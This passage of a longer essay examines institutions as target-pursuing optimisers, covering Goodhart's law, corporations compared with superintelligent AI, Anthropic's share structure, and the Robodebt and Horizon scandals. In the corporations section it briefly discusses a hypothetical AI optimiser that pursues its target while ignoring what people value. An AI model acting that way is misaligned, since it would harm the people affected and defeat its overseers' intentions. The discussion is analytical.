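Competition can push a whole industry towards a target without anyone aiming at it. Suppose airlines that keep desk specialists have nine-tenths of the market and grow by 2% a year, while airlines without them have the other tenth and grow by 5%. After 50 years the airlines without specialists have about a third of the market, and after 100 years about two-thirds. This can happen without any manager changing their mind about specialists, as long as firms have different habits, keep them, and grow faster or slower because of them. Kuipers calls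 this Darwinian selection and thinks it gives corporations a drive to survive.

The example also shows how slow selection can be when the advantage is small. Managers copying successful rivals is much faster, but somebody has to decide to copy. Stross suggests that selection has become fiercer. He told his audience that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts under 20 today, mostly because companies buy each other. He gave no source, and the figure would be weak evidence even if it were correct, because the staff and habits of a smaller company may carry on inside the larger one that buys it.

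It is also unclear what selection favours. Stross thinks it favours companies that bring in revenue, but notes that they sometimes do so by manipulating their surroundings, for example through legal battles over regulation, instead of by making better products. Kuipers thinks that responsible companies may do better in the long run, and that competition could eventually eliminate selfish ones. Both could be right about different industries. Selection explains why the surviving firms appear to share an aim, but identifying that aim requires studying the industry.

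Selection explains much less about states. There are only about two hundred of them, they rarely die, and a tax office has no competitor that could take its taxpayers. Government departments are more likely to become optimisers because someone manages them by numbers than because of selection.

Suppose a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish per hour. The manager wants them to solve problems quickly, but staff find that transferring a difficult caller to another team also finishes the call. Those who do this most earn the largest bonuses, and new recruits learn it from them. The average call gets shorter and the manager reports an improvement, while a passenger with a complicated ticketing problem goes from one team to the next. The manager chose the measure, but nobody decided that the call centre should get rid of people with difficult problems. Economists call this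 Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

DeLong mentions a much worse case, the "body count" of the Vietnam War. American commanders had no front line to judge their progress by, so they counted enemy dead. Officers whose units reported more deaths looked more successful, which gave them a reason to exaggerate and to count dead civilians as enemy soldiers. The American bank Wells Fargo set its staff demanding targets for the number of accounts opened per customer. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that employees might have opened more than two million accounts without customers' permission, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

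The Wells Fargo case does not fit easily with the idea that companies maximise profit. The fake accounts cost the bank far more than they earned, so thousands of employees were collectively maximising the number of accounts recorded rather than anything customers or shareholders wanted. In this respect the bank behaved rather like the strawberry-picking machine, but its executives could have changed the target quickly.

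### Staff, customers, courts and voters

Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a company consists of people, who can refuse to cooperate. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes this point on Arbital, a reference site whose pages on AI were largely written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. It notes that even a tobacco company is made up of humans who would object to becoming paperclips. Executives also have their own interests. They may turn down a profitable plan because they could go to prison for it, or let a rival get ahead because they are lazy.

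Refusal is a good safeguard against obviously monstrous orders, but it works less well when each person's part looks harmless. The check-in agent at Heathrow was on North's side and still could not get him a ticket. People who refuse can also lose their jobs, and Stross points out that a company can replace almost any employee, including the chief executive. Those who remain are the ones who did not refuse. Refusal therefore limits what an institution can do, fairly firmly in extreme cases, but it does not stop the smaller harms that a bad target produces.

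Companies also depend on outsiders. Arbital stresses that every corporation is surrounded by other corporations, governments, trading partners and a public with opinions, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. Many penalties fall on directors personally. For example, if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders might gain, but the people who arranged it would stand trial.

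The usual reply is that large companies help to write the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Kuipers observes that corporations spend money to influence voters, and that a company such as Exxon negotiates with most states from an equal or stronger position. Chiang gives the example of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which became dominant without raising prices for consumers and so escaped the usual test for a harmful monopoly. Neither example shows that outside checks have failed in general. In the Wells Fargo case, a regulator did catch up with the bank, though only after many customers had suffered. In any case, depending on others is not evidence that something lacks aims, since a shopkeeper depends on customers and the law and still wants to make money.

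### Too slow to be superintelligent

The claim that corporations are already superintelligent is weaker. Arbital's main argument is that organisations beat individuals only at work that many people can do at once. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have found its best player and perhaps helped them a little, and it would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves by online vote.

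According to Arbital, companies often act less intelligently than their cleverest employee, and sometimes less intelligently than their chief executive, because corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner. They cannot think faster than their staff, because adding people does not add speed, and they can do little to improve their employees' brains. *The UFAI among us* (short for "unfriendly AI"), a forum post, regards corporations as AIs but calls them badly designed because they pass information down the hierarchy well and up it poorly. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* answers "only in a limited sense".

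A superintelligent AI could rewrite its own algorithms, run much faster than a brain, and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. To add more minds, a company has to hire people, train them and persuade them to agree.

Stross would presumably accept most of this, since he calls corporations slow, but slowness matters less for an institution that can wait. Kuipers points out that perpetual existence lets a corporation benefit more from compound interest than a person can. At 5% a year, £1,000 grows to about £7,000 over forty years and to about £1.5 million over 150. Few companies last that long or keep all their earnings, but the comparison explains how an institution might accumulate more power than any individual without being clever. Wealth and patience are not forms of intelligence, and it is simpler to describe such an institution as wealthy and patient.

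Writers also disagree about what the comparison implies for AI. Chiang concluded that technology executives fear a ruthless superintelligence because they imagine it behaving like their own companies. Alexander objected that this likeness does not show the fear is unfounded. Fusion power plants would have a lot in common with stars, he wrote, but nobody concludes that we will never have fusion power. If companies and advanced AIs are both optimisers, evidence that companies ignore what people value is, if anything, a reason to worry about the AIs. Several of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and using AI only as an illustration. On that reading, Chiang may be right about companies, but he gave no reason to be less concerned about AI.

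### Seven founders and a trust

Many companies plainly do what particular people want. Kuipers disagrees, at least for large companies, arguing that a corporation's internal checks effectively prevent even a founder from changing its priorities very much, and that a chief executive lasts only while others see him as serving the company's goals. Jobs's dismissal fits that account. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, is a harder case.

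Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes who would control it. The seven co-founders' holding company owns a single special share. On almost everything except the election of most of the directors, that share carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing this majority.

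A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Their power has no end date, but it can be amended.

On this evidence Kuipers's generalisation is too strong. Identifiable people can block almost any shareholder decision at Anthropic, and ordinary investors cannot remove them. The law also gives them room, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors pursue social goals alongside profit. The founders of the website Craigslist had less freedom. In a 2010 case that Kuipers describes, they had tried to protect the site's culture at the expense of a minority shareholder, eBay, and a Delaware court ruled against them. The court held that because they had chosen to run a for-profit corporation, they had to promote its value for stockholders.

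Still, no single person or group has complete control. A company's board directs its business and appoints its chief executive, and the trustees choose most of Anthropic's board. But the trustees cannot outvote the founders on other matters. If the two bodies disagreed, the result would depend on which of them had the right to decide the question. The seven founders also have to agree on how to use their one share, so the discursive dilemma could arise among them. Anthropic might then do something that neither most founders nor most trustees favoured as a whole, which would be group agency of the limited kind that List and Pettit describe.

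A majority of votes does not protect anyone from competition either. The founders could decide that Anthropic should earn much less money, but it would then have less to spend on computing power and researchers, and its rivals would probably overtake it. The prospect of falling behind puts pressure on the founders not to make that choice. Their freedom to make it also depends on enough of them staying, because their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Anthropic would continue without their control.

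Anthropic's structure therefore counts against the idea that big companies always escape the control of the people who run them, but not against the most modest claim, that institutions behave as if they were pursuing targets. They do so because competition removes some firms and managers reward measured results. Some institutions are also agents, to the extent that their procedures can commit them to judgements that most members reject. The claim that institutions are already artificial intelligences is best treated as a metaphor.

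## How rules and procedures take decisions away from people

An institution's targets reach most people through its procedures. Passengers never see an airline's cost target, but they deal with the booking software, the phone menu and the rule about late tickets. A procedure can reduce people's individual control by stopping a complaint before it reaches anyone who could act on it, or by requiring so much paperwork that they give up. It can also base decisions on a simplified record instead of the person's actual circumstances, and it can leave staff with nothing to decide. All of this happened in the Robodebt scandal in Australia and the Horizon scandal in the United Kingdom, where official inquiries have established much of who did what.

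### Accountability sinks

Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on Davies's book, explains his idea with the example of a hotel. An executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. Later, a guest arrives and her room isn't ready. The desk clerk didn't make the cuts and can't hire anyone, so he apologises and offers a voucher. The guest can complain only to him, and the executive sees the savings but never hears about the complaint.

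In Davies's terms, the hotel has broken the link between the guest and the executive. Under what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this standard, the guest gains nothing by shouting at the clerk. Taken literally, the law is too strong, since a driver who has run someone over is still responsible despite being unable to change it. The law works better for decisions that are still open, such as next year's cleaning budget.

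The emphasis on feedback comes from Stafford Beer, who built on the work of the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. Ashby had argued that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances. The hotel clerk has only an apology and a voucher to offer guests with lost bookings, broken lifts and sick children. His chief executive would have no time for anything else if she listened to every complaint from 300 hotels, so large organisations need some kind of filter. The hotel's filter is faulty because it lets nothing through, when a monthly count of guests who had to wait for a room would probably have been enough. Beer also wanted organisations to have an alarm channel, so that news of serious trouble could skip the levels of management in between.

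In *On Violence* (1970) Arendt called "rule by Nobody" the most tyrannical kind of rule, but she did not think the system excused officials. In a 1964 lecture on personal responsibility under dictatorship, given after she had reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, she praised courts for treating a defendant as a person rather than a cog in a system. A court can ask why he became a cog or stayed one. Heidelberg puts more weight on the system and argues that thoughtlessness is part of the design of modern administration. If Heidelberg is right, someone investigating a scandal should mostly find officials who followed procedure without thinking about it. Arendt's remarks about courts suggest also looking for moments when somebody could have acted differently.

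### Administrative burden

An office can keep people from something they are entitled to without refusing them. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the costs of dealing with an organisation's procedures into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A 70-year-old widow who could get help with her food bills, for example, first has to find out that the programme exists and that someone with her savings qualifies, which is a learning cost. Compliance costs include filling in the form, finding her bank statements and sitting through an interview. She may also feel ashamed to ask or dread being accused of fraud, which are psychological costs. If she gives up at any point, the office records no refusal, and she has nothing to appeal against.

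In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), the economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo measured how much information and help with applying affect enrolment in food assistance. They identified about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible but had not enrolled, and randomly divided them into groups. One group heard nothing, another received letters saying they probably qualified, and a third received the letters and an offer of help with the application. Over the next nine months, 6% of those who heard nothing enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letters and 18% of those who were also offered help. The rules and the benefit were the same for everyone, so the letters and the offer of help together tripled enrolment.

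Most of the people offered help still did not enrol. Some may not have qualified after all, or may have thought the money was not worth having.

Economists have long argued that some hassle is useful because people who badly need a benefit will put up with it and people who don't will stay away. The Pennsylvania experiment gives this some support, since the people who enrolled because of the letters or the help were better off and less ill than those who enrolled unprompted. But Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) found in *Who Is Screened Out?* that when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, the number of recipients nearby fell by 16%, and people with little education were among the worst affected. Getting through an application depends on being good at forms as well as on need.

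Herd and Moynihan subtitled their book *Policymaking by Other Means* because they think politicians often choose these burdens. A government that would lose votes by cutting a benefit can ask for more documents instead. A government can also do the paperwork itself. American workers do not have to keep 35 years of payslips to claim a Social Security pension, because the government records their earnings throughout their careers.

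### Legibility

To keep such records, a government must know who everybody is. The political scientist James C. Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, calls this making people legible. An office cannot deal with all the variety of local life, so it records the few facts it needs in a standard form and bases its decisions on that record. If people's lives do not fit the record, the office may change how they live.

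Surnames are one of Scott's examples. In 1849 many people in the Philippines had no fixed family name, which made it hard for the Spanish colonial government to tax or keep track of them. The governor, Narciso Clavería, had officials compile an alphabetical list of surnames and send portions of it to each province, where local officials assigned the names. Some towns received only a page or two, and generations later most of their inhabitants still had surnames starting with the same letter. People had to use the surname in the register, even if they had managed perfectly well with the names their neighbours called them.

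Being legible is often an advantage. People whose names and dates of birth are on file can prove that they own their homes and are old enough for a pension, and health officials can find them during a disease outbreak. Scott accepts that a state needs this knowledge to do good as well as harm. He objects to officials who forget how much the record leaves out, particularly when the people concerned are too weak to resist. A record made for one purpose can badly mislead an office that uses it for another, as Robodebt showed.

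### From the front desk to the design team

Even with good records, somebody has to apply the rules to each case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Michael Lipsky (1980) argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public make much of government policy, because the rules never cover everything and there are always too many cases. A police officer cannot stop every speeding driver, so she chooses which ones to stop, and her choices are the policy for drivers on that road. Lipsky also described overworked staff who ration their time, favour people who are likely to do well and fall back on stereotypes.

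*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took decisions away from officials. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still see the case, but they type the facts into a program that leads them through the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software makes the decision, and the remaining staff design it, manage it or answer questions about it. The paper's examples include Dutch student grants and traffic fines. A roadside camera photographs a speeding car, a computer looks up the owner and the fine arrives in the post. A driver who was rushing his wife to hospital could have explained this to a police officer before being fined, but now he can only explain it in an appeal after the fine has been sent.

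The people who design such a system still have a lot of discretion. They must decide, for instance, whether a missing document should be scored as zero or prompt a call to the applicant. A caseworker makes that choice for one applicant at a time, but designers make it once for everyone, usually without having met any of the applicants and possibly without noticing that they are making a choice.

Suppose that 100 caseworkers each decide 1,000 applications a year and get 2% of them wrong. They make 2,000 scattered mistakes, and if one caseworker wrongly refuses an applicant, another may approve them later. Software with the same error rate also makes 2,000 mistakes, but the people affected are likely to have something in common, such as two part-time jobs, and the software will refuse them every time they apply. This is worse for those people, though the mistakes should be easier to spot, and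 one correction can fix them all, which is impossible with 100 caseworkers. How much harm the software does depends on how long a designer takes to learn of the mistake.

### The case for impersonal rules

The check-in agent who tried so hard to help North's family was kind, but an official with discretion can also use it against people they dislike. In *In Praise of Bureaucracy*, the sociologist Paul du Gay (2000) defends the official who treats everyone the same. Following Weber, he argues that setting aside one's friendships, enthusiasms and political opinions at work is difficult, and that it is a moral achievement rather than a lack of morals. Such impartiality protects, for example, a claimant who has quarrelled with the official's cousin.

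The evidence on discretion supports him. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that a Colombian applicant at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Discretion can also disadvantage a particular group. For *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2015), Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller emailed local election officials across the United States with simple questions about voting. The officials were less likely to answer when the sender had a Latino name, whereas an automatic reply would have treated all senders alike.

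A procedure can treat everybody alike and still treat them badly, so this is only a partial defence. But besides applying procedures, the officials Du Gay describes owe loyalty to the law and are supposed to tell a minister when a plan would break it. A procedure can protect people from officials' whims only if it is lawful and someone checks that it is.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight, but its tax office assesses income by the year. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used the yearly figures to look for people who had been overpaid, going back as far as the 2010–11 financial year.

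Software compared the tax office's figure for a person's earnings with what the person had reported to the department. If the tax figure was higher, the department wrote to ask why. Before the scheme, staff would often contact the employer to find out what the person had earned each fortnight. Under the scheme, the person had to supply the evidence, which for most people came to mean filling in an online form and finding payslips that might be several years old. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the software divided the year's earnings equally between the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

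Consider a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which the software averages to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. (The real rates were not very different.)

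| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Correct benefit | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit according to the average | none claimed | A$50 |

If she earned A$1,000, her benefit would fall by A$450 (half of A$900) to A$50. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

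Averaging is harmless for somebody who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* why the earnings of people on benefits are often uneven. Many do not work standard hours, and students' earnings change with the academic year, which does not match the tax year. The yearly figure was good enough for taxing people, but it could not show what they had earned in a particular fortnight without further evidence.

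Automation also let the department start about 20,000 of these reviews a week, as many as it had been starting in a year. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful.

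Some people challenged their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme carried on. Decisions at the tribunal's first level were private and did not bind the department in other cases, so it could cancel one person's debt and keep sending letters to everyone else. If the department had appealed, a higher level of the tribunal could have ruled publicly on the method, but the department did not appeal. A persistent claimant could therefore regain control of her own case without changing how the department treated anyone else, which is a clear example of the broken link that Davies describes.

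The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a local government employee, took the government to the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It later repaid or cancelled the debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

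The software could produce false debts without anyone intending harm, but people had to choose to introduce it and keep it. In 2014, before the scheme began, staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that using averages in this way was not consistent with the law. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman,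 who investigates complaints about government, when he looked into the scheme in 2017.

The commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission found that failings in the departments kept him from realising their advice was misleading. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors either, because their most important admissions cannot be used in a criminal trial and the other evidence was too weak to prove an offence.

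These findings fit poorly with the idea of rule by nobody. The ombudsman's investigation was the kind of alarm channel Beer had in mind, and it failed partly because a senior official misled the ombudsman. Withnell, too, acted more deliberately than someone following procedure without thinking. Still, two people could not have kept the scheme going alone for over four years. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, remarked on how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal. Heidelberg's account fits those officials better than it fits Withnell and Wilson.

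Robodebt is also a mixed example for critics of rigid rules. The law already had a sound rule that benefits depend on what a person earned in the fortnight in question. An official who insisted on it would have stopped the scheme, so du Gay could fairly cite the case in support of his view. But a caseworker with the time and authority to ring an employer would also have stopped many of the false debts, and the department had removed both protections.

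According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the anti-corruption commission at first declined to take up the six referrals. Hundreds of people complained to the inspector who oversees the commission, and their complaints worked because she had the power to question the decision. She found that the commissioner had a conflict of interest and that the decision was flawed, and a new investigation followed.

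### Horizon

Most British post offices are small branches run by sub-postmasters, who are self-employed and often run a shop on the same premises. From 1999 the government-owned Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon had bugs that could make it look as though money was missing when none was.

At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and compared it with the amount that Horizon showed. The Post Office treated its contract with sub-postmasters as requiring them to make good any shortfall. For some years they could set a disputed sum aside in a separate account, but the Post Office removed this option in 2005. After that, a sub-postmaster who wanted to open for the next period had to pay the money or accept it as a debt, and Horizon had no button for disputing it. They could call a helpline, but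 when Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, followed its instructions, a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled. Many sub-postmasters paid out of their savings. Others signed accounts that they knew did not match the cash so that they could open in the morning, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

The organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the suspect, held much of the evidence and brought the case. It could prosecute without going through the police or the public prosecutor.

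In court, sub-postmasters also faced a legal presumption that the computer was operating correctly. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. The presumption is rebuttable, so if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was not. The Law Gazette quotes the Law Commission's opinion that the old rule served "no useful purpose" and that the new one would work fairly.

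When a sub-postmaster was tried, the prosecution would produce a Horizon printout showing a shortfall of, say, £30,000, and the court would presume that it was right. To challenge it, she needed evidence of a fault, such as error logs or a list of known bugs, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. She could ask for these records, but the lawyers on the other side would want to know what she was looking for, and she could not tell them without seeing the records. She could say only that she had not taken the money and could not explain where it had gone. An innocent person would be expected to say just that, but to anyone who trusted the computer she sounded like a thief with no excuse.

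The presumption can mislead a court even when the computer is very reliable. If Horizon gave the correct balance in 99.9% of monthly accounts, it would still produce 12 false shortfalls a month across 12,000 branches, or 144 a year. If dishonest sub-postmasters caused another 144, half of all the unexplained shortfalls would come from the software. Courts see only the branches where something has gone wrong, and in those cases the chance that the computer is at fault is far higher than one in a thousand.

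Sources disagree about how much the presumption contributed. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, says that the Post Office relied on it in prosecuting hundreds of people. But Nick Wallis, a journalist who has covered the scandal for years, writes in *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published on Post Office Scandal, that as far as he knows, nobody ever quoted it in a case against a sub-postmaster. Both could be right, because the presumption spares the prosecution from having to prove that a computer was working correctly, even if the prosecution never mentions the rule. The contract also mattered. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, he could not afford a lawyer. The judge held in 2007 that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show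 that they were wrong. He lost and went bankrupt.

Silence about known faults probably mattered more than either. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, stood trial for theft in October 2010, and her lawyers had repeatedly asked for Horizon data. By then Fujitsu had written up a bug that affected the accounts of about 60 branches and had discussed it with the Post Office, but the jury did not hear about it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had known about bugs and failed to tell the courts. The people the Post Office had prosecuted did not learn of this advice until 2020. The government has pointed out that getting rid of the presumption would not stop somebody from misleading a court, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption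 that computer evidence is always correct*.

The public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon IT system published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It covers compensation and the effects on victims, which the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, called "disastrous" in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted, that at least 59 contemplated suicide, and that the inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened. Williams also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, and The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* adds that some senior people did know, but the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was accurate.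 By the time it responded to the report, 9,100 people had received over £1.2 billion in compensation, according to Railton's *We apologise unreservedly*.

Nigel Railton, who chairs the Post Office, said in its statement on the inquiry's report that "Lots of people made choices over two decades". That is true, but it leaves out which people made which choices. The first volume leaves most of this to the rest of the final report. In Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, Wallis wrote that the rest could not appear before September 2026 and that the police were waiting for it before recommending charges. It is already clear, though, that software bugs produced the false shortfalls and that people decided to take sub-postmasters to court over them. At least some of those people had reason to doubt the figures.

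The presumption was still in force after the scandal, and in February 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to replace it by amending a bill on victims and courts. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she objected that text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle register all come from computers, and courts could come to a standstill if somebody had to vouch for every one. She saw a much better case for changing the rule where a conviction rests mainly on what a computer has produced. The government's consultation had made a similar distinction, proposing to cover software that generates evidence, as Horizon did, but not devices that merely record it.

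The amendment's supporters doubted that it would cause the courts to stop functioning. When the debate resumed in March, Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for sub-postmasters for many years, read out the minister's list of countries with stricter rules, according to Parallel Parliament. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. He pointed out that this had not happened to the courts in either country. The sponsors withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The committee, too, was worried about the consequences of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working.

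Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, a program that some branches had used before Horizon. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself over Horizon and still seemed to be arguing that the computer could not be wrong. The sub-postmaster in one of the Capture cases had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the court to hear her case.

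## Measures of control over one's own life

Robodebt and Horizon show how badly an institution can treat people, but not whether people in general have less control than they used to. In the same years, millions of Australians received the right benefit and millions of Britons posted parcels without trouble. The general trend has to be measured with surveys and statistics that cover whole populations, and most of these support the optimistic view.

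### Satisfaction with the freedom to choose

Every year the polling company Gallup asks people in most of the world's countries whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. According to Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026), a median of 82% of people across 138 countries were satisfied in 2025. The median was 71% in 2006, when the series began, and fell to 65% in 2008 as the financial crisis spread. Most of the later rise happened before 2017, and the figure has stayed near 80% since.

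The rise is broad. Gallup surveyed 108 countries in both 2006 and 2025, and satisfaction went up by at least ten percentage points in 54 of them. It went down by that much in only eight. The largest changes were:

| Largest rises | Points | Large falls | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | +54 | Greece | −22 |
| Albania | +42 | Lebanon | −18 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | +39 | United States | −16 |
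| Serbia | +38 | France | −15 |
| Montenegro | +37 | United Kingdom | −13 |
| Georgia, Moldova | +34 | Canada | −10 |

All seven countries with the largest rises used to be under communist rule. Across the 29 countries that Gallup groups together in the Balkans, the Caucasus and central and eastern Europe, the median rose from 49% in 2009 to 82% in 2025. Kosovo was still under United Nations administration in 2006, and its citizens needed a visa to visit most of the European Union until 2024. The end of such restrictions probably explains some of its gain.

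### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey, which academics have run since 1981, has a question that comes closer to measuring individual control. *Who Feels Free* (2022), from Exploring the Problem Space, quotes its wording. The survey first tells respondents that some people feel they have completely free choice, while others feel that what they do has no real effect on what happens to them. Respondents then rate their own "freedom of choice and control" over how their life turns out, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). The bottom of the scale is very close to how zero bits of empowerment would feel.

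The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, used it to argue that people around the world were gaining control. In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), he and his colleagues found that happiness rose in 45 of 52 countries between 1981 and 2007. They attributed this to a growing sense of free choice, which they traced to economic development, democratisation and greater social tolerance.

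Results from the same study, recorded in the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, give that explanation some support. Where a country's average sense of choice rose by one point, its life satisfaction tended to rise by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The link shrank to a third of a point after the researchers allowed for changes in income, democracy, tolerance, religiosity and national pride. The link with happiness, measured by a separate four-point question, was small, and after the same adjustments it could have been due to chance. Countries that started out with more felt freedom did not reliably become happier afterwards, so it is hard to say whether one causes the other, or in which direction.

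Within countries, people who feel more control over their lives also tend to be more satisfied with them. *The Freedom to Be Happy*, an analysis of more than 600,000 answers up to 2022, found that average life satisfaction was 4.8 out of 10 among people who felt least in control and 7.9 among those who felt most in control. Felt control predicted satisfaction better than health or income did. This could mean that control matters a great deal to people, or that cheerful people give high ratings in general.

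Christian Welzel, one of Inglehart's collaborators, has a theory of where the extra control comes from. In *Freedom Rising* (2014), he divides what he calls human empowerment into three parts. Resources such as money and education make people able to act on their choices. "Emancipative values", which prize independent choice and equal opportunity, make them want to. Civic entitlements, or legal rights, allow them to. Resources tend to come first. Someone who spends all day finding food has little use for the right to publish a newspaper, but a shopkeeper with savings and a printer may want that right and resent officials who deny it. *The theory of human development*, an earlier paper that Welzel co-wrote, reports that resources, values and rights go together in every region the survey covers.

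In the survey's seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, the pattern across countries is less clear. Exploring the Problem Space counted the people who chose 8, 9 or 10. More than 40% did so in China, Iran and Myanmar, but fewer than a quarter did in Japan. (The interviews in Myanmar took place before the military coup of 2021.) Part of the difference may be due to method, because the Japanese answered by post or online, whereas in most countries an interviewer asked the question face to face. People may well describe their lives more positively in person. Exploring the Problem Space also suggests that some people may consider themselves free if they have some choice within constraints, while others think any constraint makes them less free.

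### Longer lives and shorter hours

The resources in Welzel's theory can be measured without asking anyone how they feel. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices. It estimates that their number fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990, over 40% of the world's population, to about 800 million in 2025, roughly 10%. Life expectancy at birth rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 in 2024, according to United Nations figures. Adults had an average of about three years of schooling in 1950 and have nearly nine now.

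Women's legal position has improved too. Women had, on average, less than half of men's legal rights in 1970 and more than three-quarters by 2023, according to a World Bank index that covers matters such as work, marriage and property. The figure is about 64% on a newer version of the index, which adds childcare and protection from violence.

Working hours have fallen furthest in countries that industrialised early. A full-time worker in Germany or the United States worked more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870. Americans now average about 1,800 and Germans about 1,340, although some of the fall comes from the spread of part-time jobs. A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 5,840 hours a year, so work has fallen from over half of waking life to under a third in the United States and under a quarter in Germany.

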